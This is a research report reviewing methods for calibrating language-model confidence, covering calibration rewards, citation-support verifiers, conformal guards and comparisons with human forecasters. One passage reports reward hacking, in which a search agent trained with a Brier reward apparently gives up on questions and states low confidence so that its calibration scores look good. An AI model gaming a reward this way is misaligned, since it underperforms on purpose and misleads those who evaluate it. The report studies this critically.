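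Damani and colleagues had good results with RLCR on similar questions, using Qwen2.5-7B. Rewarding correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0%, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. RLCR gave an accuracy of 62.1%, an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. On six other sets of questions, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, still far better than the 0.46 from rewarding correctness alone.

Asking the model to analyze its uncertainty accounts for only a small part of RLCR's improvement in calibration. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained for correctness to do this, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. The researchers compared confidence only with whether the answer matched the reference answer. They did not score whether the paragraphs given to the model supported its answer.

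### Training a search agent

Xuan and colleagues applied these ideas to the search agents that had become so confident in their wrong answers. They tried the Brier reward with an adjustable weight λ,

R = A − λ(q − A)²,

and a new design, the margin-separated calibration reward. It gives

1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a correct answer and −β₂q² for a wrong one,

where β₁ and β₂ are positive constants. A correct answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never earns more than 0. With the Brier reward at λ = 1, by contrast, a correct answer given with a confidence of 0 earns no more than a wrong one.

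The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter agent on Natural Questions. For comparison, the second row gives results with temperature scaling applied to the agent trained for correctness.

| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Correctness, then temperature scaling | 43.1% | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Brier, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
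| Brier, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

The agent trained with λ = 1 scores best on ECE and AUROC, but it answers only half as many questions correctly. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the agent appears to give up on questions and report low confidence. Such failures are easy to tell from real answers, which would explain the high AUROC.

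In theory, an honest attempt always scores higher on average under this reward than a deliberate failure. But for a question that the agent has a 10% chance of getting right, the difference is only 0.01, compared with 0.07 when λ = 1/3. Noise in training may obscure such a small difference, particularly when the agent has to carry out several searches before it receives any reward. Tan and colleagues, who gave their models the evidence directly, saw no comparable loss of accuracy at λ = 1.

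The margin-separated reward isn't always honest. For an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p[1 + β₁ − β₁(1 − q)²] − (1 − p)β₂q².

Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives

2pβ₁(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)β₂q = 0,

and therefore

q = pβ₁ / (pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂).

The confidence the agent does best to state equals its true chance, p, for every p only if β₁ = β₂. If β₁ is twice β₂, an agent whose true chance is 0.50 does best to state 0.67. Xuan and colleagues require only that β₁ and β₂ be positive. A general theorem by Tan and colleagues leads to the same condition, β₁ = β₂.

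When the constants are equal, the margin-separated reward is a rescaled version of the weighted Brier reward. With both at 0.5, it is exactly 1.5 times the weighted Brier reward with λ = 1/3, and multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't change which behavior is best. The weighted Brier reward also leaves a margin between correct and wrong answers whenever λ is below 1. The small difference between the last two rows may therefore be due more to the strength of the penalty, unequal constants or chance than to the new design.

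The comparison with temperature scaling is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers set the temperature to 1.5 instead of fitting it. A temperature high enough to bring every score to about 0.50 would have given the original agent an ECE of about 0.07 on these questions, far below the trained agent's 0.303. Those scores would be nearly useless to a reader, so the fall in ECE is poor evidence that training works better than recalibration. The rise in AUROC from 0.600 to 0.699 is better evidence, since no temperature could have produced it. As with RLCR, the reward depended on whether the answer was correct.

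### Choosing documents by their likely effect

Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, attach confidence to a retrieved document before the model has written anything. Their system, CalibRAG, has a separate forecasting function,

f(t, q, d) = estimated probability that the user will decide correctly,

where q is the query, d is a document, and t represents how varied the user's decisions are. (The paper calls t a temperature, but it has nothing to do with temperature scaling.)

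To create training labels, the researchers retrieved 20 documents for each query and had a language model write advice based on each one. A second language model played the user and answered the original question ten times using the advice. If seven of the ten answers were correct, the document's label was 0.7. They then trained the forecasting function with the logarithmic score.

For each new question, CalibRAG retrieves 20 documents, scores them and passes the best one to the model that writes the advice. If the best score is below 0.50, CalibRAG can rewrite the query and search again. The user sees the score with the advice.

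On HotpotQA, decisions based on CalibRAG were right 42% of the time, with an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.72. When GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the documents, the figures were 39%, 0.248 and 0.61. The difference in ECE is partly due to an unfair comparison, because the researchers treated GPT-3.5's ranking scores as probabilities, though they aren't designed to be used that way.

CalibRAG gives each document its own score and is trained on labels that record whether a simulated user's decision is correct. Scoring documents separately brings it closer to the claim–citation pair than most methods, but a high score doesn't mean that the document supports the advice. If the simulated user can already give the Moon's distance without help, it will answer correctly after reading advice based on an article about tides, and the article will get a high label. The score also can't reflect mistakes in the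 advice, because the system computes it before the advice exists.

### Rules for unhelpful passages

Liu and colleagues, whose experiments with contradictory and irrelevant passages appear in the previous section, also proposed a remedy. It starts from three rules:

1. If the passages contradict one another, the model should rely on its own knowledge.
2. If some passages are irrelevant, the model should answer as if they were absent.
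3. If no passage helps, the model should again rely on its own knowledge.

Adding the rules to the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average expected calibration error (ECE) across four question sets from 0.411 to 0.314. It lowered ECE for the other three models too, but all three became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers had each model write several responses to questions from HotpotQA, judging every passage before giving an answer and a confidence. They kept the responses that judged the passages correctly and followed the rules, and from these chose the ones with the lowest Brier score. Training on about 2,000 examples lowered Llama's ECE to 0.266 and raised its AUROC from 0.605 to 0.751. Training on the answers and confidence numbers without the reasoning left ECE higher, at 0.353, so the passage judgments seem to matter. After full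 training, the four models' average ECEs were still between 0.26 and 0.34, too high for a reader to rely on the stated confidence.

The confidence labels again depended on whether the answers were correct. The passage judgments are closer to measuring support, since they record whether a passage can answer the question, but the model gives them as verdicts without a probability. A model that followed the first and third rules could also give well-calibrated answers with bad citations, since the answers would come from its memory and not from the passages.

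*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) divides claims into those that are faithful to the retrieved text and those that aren't. It fits a separate isotonic curve to each group, because the same score can mean different things depending on whether the text supports the claim. But both curves still predict whether a claim is true, rather than whether the text supports it.

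### Changing the wording to match the number

A corrected confidence score is of little use in a product that shows only text. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for rewriting the answer so that it sounds as confident as it should. The "retrieval" in the title refers to retrieving hedging phrases, not sources.

In one method, three language models stand in for human readers and estimate how confident an answer sounds. Platt scaling corrects the average of their estimates. The system then searches a list of phrases such as "probably" for those that convey about the corrected level of confidence, and another model works them into the answer. The method can also start from token probabilities or from agreement among repeated samples.

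Yeh and colleagues fitted the correction on 30% of each of three question sets and tested it on the rest. Rewriting reduced the calibration error of the wording by 38% to 43% when the correction started from the original wording, and by 45% to 59% when it started from agreement among samples. Corrections fitted on one set also helped on the others, though usually less. They measured calibration against whether the answer was correct, and language models again judged how confident the new wording sounded.

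A model can easily hedge the wrong claim when it cites a source. "The Moon is probably 384,400 km away" expresses doubt about the distance, but the doubt may be about what the linked article says. In that case, the model would have to write something like "this article appears to give the distance as 384,400 km".

Hedging a claim can also change whether its source supports it. A guideline reporting that a drug may reduce falls supports the hedged claim, but not the claim that the drug reduces falls. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* describes this kind of mismatch. The hedged sentence therefore needs a new check, because the probability that led to the hedge applied to the original sentence.

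### Correcting confidence in the citation itself

To fit any of these corrections to citation support, a developer would need the system's own claims and sources, its confidence in each pair, and a reliable verdict on whether the source supports the claim. Estimating a support rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to 96 independent citations. Estimating separate rates for three levels of stated confidence would take nearly 300 citations, and more if many of the citations come from the same answers. A system that covers both law and medicine may need a separate set of citations for each field.

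Automatic verdicts would be cheaper, but the correction would inherit the verifier's errors unless people checked a sample at every level of confidence.

Labeled pairs of this kind exist. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) describes a competition entry trained on 2,162 pairs of a claim and a cited paper. The paper supports the claim in 1,029 of them. In the others, the claim overstates the paper's findings (375), the paper is on the topic but lacks the evidence (376), or the paper is irrelevant (382). The entry includes a step called "class-wise calibration", but the competition scores only how well systems choose the label and find the right paragraphs. Its results therefore don't show whether the probabilities match the observed frequencies. The probabilities also come from a verifier, not from the model that wrote the claim.

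*Trust but Verify* (2026) likewise gives each pair of claim and evidence a label and a confidence score. Its "recalibration" step changes the label to "not enough information" if the score is below 0.6. That may prevent some mistakes, but the scores themselves stay as they were. (Methods that choose such a threshold with a statistical guarantee come up in the next section.)

Other systems attach confidence to individual statements in long answers, which suits citations, but they judge that confidence by whether the statements are true. *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to put a number from 0 to 10 after every sentence, defined in its instructions as certainty that the sentence is factually correct. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) presents a deep research agent that gives confidence scores for the claims in its reports. The paper describes the score as reflecting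 how well the evidence supports a conclusion, but tests its calibration on questions with known answers. The agent's normalized calibration error was 0.34, only slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4's 0.36.

None of these methods trains a model to state how likely its own source is to support its claim and then tests that number against the source. The RLCR reward could be adapted by replacing correctness with support:

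R = S − (C − S)²,

where C is the stated confidence that the source supports the claim and S is 1 if it does. By the same calculation as before, the model would do best by choosing the source most likely to support the claim and reporting that probability honestly.

If this reward were used alone, a model would receive the full reward for falsely claiming that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, as long as it cited a travel guide that says so. The reward would also favor easy claims copied almost word for word from a page. A developer would therefore want to reward truth and usefulness as well, and ask the model to state its confidence in the claim and in the citation separately. If an automatic verifier supplied S during training, the model would learn to predict the verifier's judgments, including its mistaken ones.

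## Can a checker guarantee to catch unsupported citations?

A checker can guarantee to catch a chosen share of unsupported citations, but only on average, and only if the examples used to set its threshold resemble the citations it later checks. A verifier separate from the writing model scores how well each source supports its claim, and a person reviews the citations that score below the threshold. The guarantee doesn't depend on the writing model's confidence.

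### How to set the threshold

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that set thresholds from examples with known outcomes. Goo and colleagues use it in their guard for citations. A developer first collects n citations that people have labeled as unsupported, and the verifier scores each from 0 to 1. She also chooses α, the share of unsupported citations she is willing to miss. She then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

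k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The guard flags every new citation that scores at or below that value.

With 25 examples and α = 0.10, the formula gives 26 × 0.90 = 23.4, so k = 24 and the threshold is the second-highest score. If the system produces another unsupported citation of the same kind, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 26 scores. In 24 of those 26 positions, it is no higher than the threshold, so the guard catches it with probability 24/26, or 92%. For any n, the probability is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is rounded up.

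The proof assumes only that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. It holds even for a useless verifier, such as one that assigns random scores, but the guard would then have to flag about 90% of all citations to catch 90% of the unsupported ones.

Eight examples are too few for a useful 90% guarantee. The formula gives k = ⌈9 × 0.90⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score. Using the highest of the eight as the threshold would catch a new unsupported citation with probability 8/9, or 89%. The only way to guarantee 90% is to flag every citation, which is the rule for this case in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021). Avoiding this takes at least nine examples for a 90% guarantee, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

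Goo and colleagues tested the rule on QASA, a set of questions about research papers in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Other passages from the same paper served as unsupported citations. With 25 examples and a 90% target, the rule caught 92% of new unsupported citations, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data. A naive threshold, which cuts off the lowest 90% of the example scores, caught 85%. With 200 examples, both caught about 90%, so the correction matters mainly when labels are scarce.

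A developer has only one set of examples, so her threshold may be worse than average. According to a formula from Angelopoulos and Bates, a threshold based on 25 examples has a 27% chance of catching fewer than 90% of unsupported citations in the long run, and a 3% chance of catching fewer than 80%. With 200 examples, the catch rate still falls below 90% nearly half the time, but rarely below 86%.

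### Easy examples and harder mistakes

The unsupported citations from QASA were easy to recognize. A random passage from a paper often has little to do with the answer, and the verifier, AttrScore-3B, gave these pairs an average score of 0.20. Real mistakes can be more plausible, such as an article on tides cited for the Moon's distance. Goo and colleagues therefore applied the QASA thresholds to 71 pairs from SciFact that people had labeled as unsupported. These pairs averaged 0.50.

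| Target catch rate | Threshold | Caught on QASA | Caught on SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 0.47 | 94% | 44% |
| 98% | 0.63 | 98% | 61% |

The 95% interval for the 37% runs from 26% to 48%, so the small sample can't explain the shortfall. The proof is still correct, but it assumes that the new scores are exchangeable with the old ones, and they were not. SciFact is a hard test because its unsupported passages contradict the claim using much the same words. Goo and colleagues expect the catch rate in practice to lie between the two columns, and a developer can't tell where without labeling some of her own system's citations.

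The remedy is to reset the threshold using unsupported citations from the system that the guard will check. This can create much more work for reviewers. Catching 90% of the SciFact pairs requires a threshold of 0.83, at which the guard flags about 46% of the citations in real answers, compared with 3% to 6% at the original threshold. If 100 out of 1,000 citations were unsupported, a reviewer would have to read about 460 citations to find 90 of the unsupported ones.

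Goo and colleagues advise labeling at least 200 flagged citations from the new system. A random sample of all its citations would be safer, because it would include mistakes that the guard missed. Every flagged citation scores at or below the old threshold, so a threshold set from flagged citations alone could never be higher than the old one. But a random sample requires more labeling. If one citation in ten is unsupported, a random sample of 200 contains only about 20 usable examples, and finding 200 takes about 2,000 labels.

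Small differences between the examples and the new cases can matter too. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use conformal prediction to select passages that support or contradict a claim. They set an 80% target and took both the calibration examples and the test claims from FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, but their method included a contradicting passage for only 67% of the claims that had one. But a mismatch is not always harmful. *CARE* (2026), which limits omissions from medical summaries, used thresholds from one dataset on another and stayed within its 15% limit in 19 of 20 cases, though its thresholds were already cautious.

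Before flagging a citation, the guard looks for a better source among the passages already retrieved. A keyword search proposes a passage, and the verifier scores it. On QASA, the search ranked a correct passage first 69% of the time. In real answers, though, most claims that deserved a flag had no supporting passage to cite instead. The guarantee doesn't cover these replacements, because the guard picks them for their high scores.

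### Why few flags can hide many bad citations

Goo and colleagues used open models to reproduce two published research agents, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. At the 0.42 threshold, the guard flagged 3.3% of citations from OpenScholar and 6.1% from PaperQA2. A verifier's errors distort flag rates as they do support rates, so these figures can't be read as the share of citations that were unsupported.

From the flag rate alone, a developer can estimate how much reviewing to expect, but not how many citations are unsupported. If the guard catches 37% of unsupported citations and never flags a supported one, a flag rate of 6.1% implies that about 16% of citations are unsupported. But if it wrongly flags 6% of supported citations, as AttrScore-3B did at its usual cut-off in the larger SciFact test, almost every flag could be a false alarm.

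### A catch rate is not a probability of support

The guarantee concerns the probability that the guard flags an unsupported citation. A reader needs a different probability, which is the chance that the source of an unflagged citation supports the claim. In the next example, a guard checks 1,000 citations from each of two systems. It catches 90% of the unsupported citations and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones.

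| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported citations | 50 | 400 |
| Unsupported citations that the guard misses | 5 | 40 |
| All unflagged citations | 860 | 580 |
| Unsupported share of unflagged citations | 0.6% | 6.9% |

The catch rate is the same for both systems, but an unflagged citation from system B is about 12 times as likely to be unsupported. To give readers a calibrated probability of support, the developer would also need to label supported citations and recalibrate the verifier's scores as described in the previous section.

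Limiting the error rate among accepted items is harder than guaranteeing a catch rate. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) studied this for verifiers that judge whether a model's reasoning led to the correct answer. A standard method that tries 20 thresholds needs at least 51 accepted examples with no errors to show with 90% confidence that at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong. When Balaji applied thresholds to a harder set of problems, the error rate exceeded its limit in 40 of 45 comparisons, though it never did on easier sets.

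A guaranteed catch rate also doesn't make the verdict on each claim reliable. When Jenkins and Cardei replaced their verifier with a weaker one, their method still included a supporting passage for 88% of the claims that had one, compared with 92% before. But the accuracy of its verdicts fell from 90% to 52%. In a small trial with live search, the method marked as supported 54.5% of the claims for which the search had found no supporting passage.

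These guarantees about support do not establish that a claim is true. Goo and colleagues also applied their verifier to PubMedQA, where the task is to decide whether a medical study's conclusion is yes or no. The verifier agreed with the correct answers about as often as expected by chance (κ = 0.02), as they had predicted.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Earlier work used conformal prediction to limit how often answers contain false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split GPT-4's answers into short claims, scored each claim and deleted those below a threshold. To set the threshold, they labeled the claims in 50 answers from each dataset by hand and found the lowest threshold for each answer at which all the remaining claims were correct. They then sorted these thresholds and chose one high enough that a new answer of the same kind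 has no false claims left with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the chosen error rate.

For short biographies, this method raised the share of fully correct answers from 25–30% to about 80%, but removed about half the claims. It needs no reviewer, but it counts an empty answer as correct and doesn't check citations.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on answers written from reference texts. When they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, the share of fully correct answers fell well below the target. Adding similar false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty because, as with the citation guard, the harder examples made the threshold stricter. A better verifier would leave fewer answers empty, and it need not be large. In these tests,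 small entailment models matched or beat language models while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

### When false alarms outnumber real errors

A high catch rate helps little if reviewers must work through too many false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured this for verifiers that check bibliography entries. Its benchmark has 2,526 entries, some accurate and others with errors such as an invented paper, swapped authors or the wrong conference. It doesn't test whether a source supports a claim.

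The verifiers wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of the accurate entries. More than half of the benchmark's entries contain errors, but Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic rate for papers submitted to conferences. The table applies the benchmark results to 1,000 references, 20 of them false. The last column gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the verifiers' confidence in their verdicts on the benchmark.

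| Verifier | False references caught | Accurate references flagged | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 0.297 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 20 | 158 of 980 | 0.041 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 of 20 | 688 of 980 | 0.316 |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 of 20 | 36 of 980 | 0.117 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best-calibrated confidence on the benchmark, where 87% of its flags were right, but that calibration would not carry over to real submissions. If 2% of references were false, only about 10% of its flags would be right, so confidence that matched the benchmark would be far too high.

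Models caught more false references when they could search databases, but they also raised more false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 43% of accurate entries when it could use lookup tools, about 3.4 times its rate without them. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database lacks some real papers. Most models were also more likely to wrongly flag papers published after their training data ended. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of accurate entries in the main test, which mostly covers papers from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025.

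The combination in the table's last row did best. It uses a program called bibtex-updater to check each entry against databases, and the language model examines only the entries that the program can't settle. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the benchmark. Even so, nearly two thirds of the combination's flags would be false alarms at the 2% rate. The researchers recommend that a person check every flag before anyone accuses an author of inventing a reference.

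## How does the calibration of expert forecasters differ from that of models?

Some human experts are very well calibrated and others are badly overconfident, depending largely on how soon they find out whether they were right. Language models tend to make forecasts that are too extreme, although a simple correction removes much of the error on similar questions. By autumn 2026 the best AI systems had roughly caught up with leading human forecasters in accuracy, but that doesn't show they are equally well calibrated. These results all concern the probability that an event will happen, not confidence that a cited source supports a claim.

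### Weather forecasters, doctors and political experts

American weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. The National Weather Service has published probabilities of rain since 1965. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, 1977) compared more than 17,000 such forecasts for Chicago with the weather that followed. The forecast probabilities closely matched how often it rained.

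Doctors did much worse in a study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead (1981), *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*. Doctors at a clinic examined 1,531 patients with a cough and, before seeing any X-rays, estimated each patient's chance of having pneumonia. Of the patients they gave a nearly 90% chance, fewer than one in five had it. Some of the doctors may have been expressing caution rather than belief, since missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, but their estimates would still have badly misled a reader who took them literally.

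Political experts are also overconfident. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts over about two decades. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as more, less or about the same economic growth. The experts would have scored better on average by giving each outcome a probability of one third. According to Nate Silver's summary in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), about 15% of the events the experts called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they called certain did not.

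Tetlock then helped run the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a four-year forecasting tournament that began in 2011 and was funded by a US intelligence agency. After each year, the project put the most accurate 2% or so into teams and called them superforecasters. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the first superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.25 in the first year, compared with 0.37 for everyone else. These scores use Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, so they equal about 0.125 and 0.185 on the 0-to-1 scale used elsewhere in this report. Superforecasters were better calibrated than other volunteers and better at telling which events would happen.

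The usual explanation for these differences is feedback. Weather forecasters answer almost the same question every day, learn the answer within a day or so, and have their forecasts scored. A doctor may never hear what became of a patient. Political experts often make predictions too vague to score, about events years away. This explanation is plausible, but the professions also differ in many other ways, including how predictable their subjects are. The Good Judgment Project provides stronger evidence on training and teamwork, because it randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. Tetlock and Gardner report that about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals.

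Combining the forecasts of many people usually helps too. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### Have models become as accurate as superforecasters?

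The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark used to regularly test models on questions about future events and compare them with superforecasters. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) repeats ForecastBench's early results, in which superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the general public about 0.121 and the best models about 0.122.

The gap has since closed or nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. It was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting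 platforms.

However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems have mostly answered different questions since then. ForecastBench adjusts the scores for difficulty, but the Institute says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the Institute accepts the underlying point and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

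Forecasters on ForecastBench also see the market price, which is a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much they improve on it. The scores below are for market questions in August 2026, on an index where 100 is perfect.

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price they saw, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
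| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models would have scored better by copying the market price. Three quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than they would have by doing so. Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market and that none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. That test is a little harsh, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while forecasters saw the price from ten days earlier. The superforecasters also had the price, so the comparison between them and Cassi AI is fair in this respect.

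The forecasting platform Metaculus offers a more direct comparison, since people and AI systems answer the same questions there at the same time. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. The bots scored −1.25 against the professionals (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means a tie, up from −20.03 a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap shrank to −0.26 in the summer, which is far from statistically significant. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

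The systems that match top forecasters are usually specialized. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these specialized systems. All these comparisons rank forecasters by overall accuracy, which doesn't measure how well calibrated each one is.

### How well calibrated are models' forecasts?

The October 2026 test by Wang and colleagues does measure calibration. To avoid waiting for results, they asked agents in autumn 2026 to forecast as if it were July 1, using only pages published before that date. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were about equally accurate, but Astra was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.058 compared with 0.110 for Opus.

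Searching improved calibration for seven of the eight models, lowering their ECE. ECE rose from 0.125 to 0.139 for the eighth, a small open model called Qwen3.6-35B, although its Brier score improved. Search had also made the small agent trained by Xuan and colleagues more confident in its wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues also compared the agents with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. Without search, all the agents were less accurate than the market on the 54 questions compared. With search, six of the eight came close to the market's accuracy, and the best three were slightly ahead. But 54 questions are too few to establish such a small advantage. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a 0.02 improvement in Brier score over a market takes about 350 questions, and the best agent's lead was probably about that size. The comparison doesn't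 include the market's ECE, so it can't show whether people or agents were better calibrated.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for people and models on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Its table also includes two versions of the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator (BBC), a method for correcting forecasts.

| Forecast | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
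|---|---|---|---|
| Human crowd | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.958 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, as stated | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| With Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| With BBC, trained on outcomes | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.732 |
| With BBC, trained on outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |

Before correction, Claude Sonnet 4 was worse than the crowd on every measure. After correction, it was better calibrated than the crowd, but its Brier score was still twice the crowd's. The best correction closed only about a quarter of the gap in Brier score, and most of the crowd's advantage was in discrimination.

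The crowd probably also had more information. People on these platforms can follow the news until a question closes, while the paper describes no search tool for the models, and every test question was resolved after their training data ended. The table is therefore better evidence that accuracy and calibration don't always go together than that people reason better than models about the future. It also involves an older model, so it is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

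### A calibrator that learns from human forecasts

An outcome gives little information about how uncertain a forecaster should have been. If an event happens, forecasts of 60% and 90% both look reasonable. The average probability that human forecasters give and how much they disagree provide more information, and Dai and colleagues built BBC to learn from both.

BBC treats the probability p of an event as unknown. It describes p with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The event then happens with probability p:

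p ~ Beta(α, β), outcome ~ Bernoulli(p).

The mean of the curve is the corrected forecast, and its variance measures how unsure the calibrator is about that forecast:

mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / ((α + β)²(α + β + 1)).

For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.60. Their standard deviations are about 0.07 and 0.20, so the first puts the probability fairly close to 60%, while the second allows almost anything from 20% to 95%. Training on outcomes alone can't favor one over the other, because the penalty depends only on the mean and is −ln 0.60 for both if the event happens.

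Dai and colleagues therefore add a second penalty for the difference between the curve and the spread of human forecasts. On Metaculus, that spread comes from individual forecasters. Polymarket has no individual forecasts, so they use the spread of market prices over time, which is a looser measure of disagreement. The calibrator mixes five beta curves so that it can represent a crowd divided into groups with different forecasts.

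The calibrator is a small language model with a billion parameters. It takes the question and the first model's forecast as input, but it doesn't need access to that model's internals. It was trained on 7,824 questions resolved by April 2025. Unlike Platt scaling, it can raise AUROC, because it can adjust two forecasts of 70% differently if the questions differ.

Platt scaling, without human forecasts or BBC, achieved most of the improvement on familiar questions, lowering ECE from 0.104 to 0.034. Adding human forecasts to BBC lowered ECE from 0.036 to 0.027, a difference about the size of the variation between training runs. If ECE was calculated with ten evenly filled bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.025 on this many questions by chance, so there was little room left for improvement.

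BBC's advantage was clearer when Dai and colleagues applied the corrections, without retraining them, to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. For the open model Qwen3-32B, Platt scaling raised ECE from 0.097 to 0.148, while BBC lowered it to 0.059. A correction that takes the question into account seems to transfer better than one that adjusts every 70% forecast the same way.

Forecasts with a higher variance had larger errors, but when the researchers asked the original models how confident they were in their forecasts, the answers had little relation to the errors.

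### When does searching improve a forecast?

Searching usually improves a forecast, but the benefit depends on the subject and the timing. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, had ten models forecast 150 markets on Kalshi at five points between opening and closing, both with and without web search. They compared each model with the market price at the time, which the models could not see:

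skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score).

A skill of 0 means the model is as accurate as the market, and a negative skill means it is less accurate. Search raised the overall skill of each of the ten models by 0.14 to 0.59, but it lowered skill in six of the 50 combinations of model and time. The researchers give no confidence intervals, so some of those six drops may be due to chance.

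Search helped every model with economic statistics and sports, but it made seven of the ten worse on political questions. GPT-5.2 was almost level with the market on these questions without search (−0.005) but well behind with it (−0.484). Wang and colleagues similarly found little or no average gain from search on geopolitical questions. They suggest that coverage before such events is largely commentary and competing predictions, whereas economic news often contains a decisive fact.

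For example, without search, models gave a 60% to 83% chance that the Bank of Korea would leave its interest rate unchanged in July 2026. Articles from before the decision reported that the bank's committee was split, inflation was accelerating and the governor had hinted at an increase. After reading them, every model lowered its estimate to 30% or less, and the bank later raised the rate.

Search can't correct a mistake that nearly everybody makes. Models put the chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would gross more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend at 72% to 99%. Most published forecasts agreed, and the less optimistic ones had little effect on the models' estimates. The film grossed $43.1 million, less than any published forecast.

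Timing mattered in *TimeSeek* because market forecasts improve as information accumulates. Soon after the markets opened, Claude Opus 4.5 with search had a skill of 0.167, meaning its Brier score was about 17% lower than the market's. Just before they closed, its skill was −0.829, meaning its score was about 83% higher. The late figure may overstate the gap, because the market's errors are often tiny by then and even a small extra error makes a large ratio.

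### Who is too extreme, and who hedges?

Political experts and uncorrected models both give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Dai and colleagues' reliability diagrams show this for models' stated forecasts. The problem was worse when they derived forecasts from token probabilities, with ECE above 0.2 for all three models tested. Those models wrote out their reasoning before answering yes or no, and the reasoning often pushed the probability toward 0 or 1.

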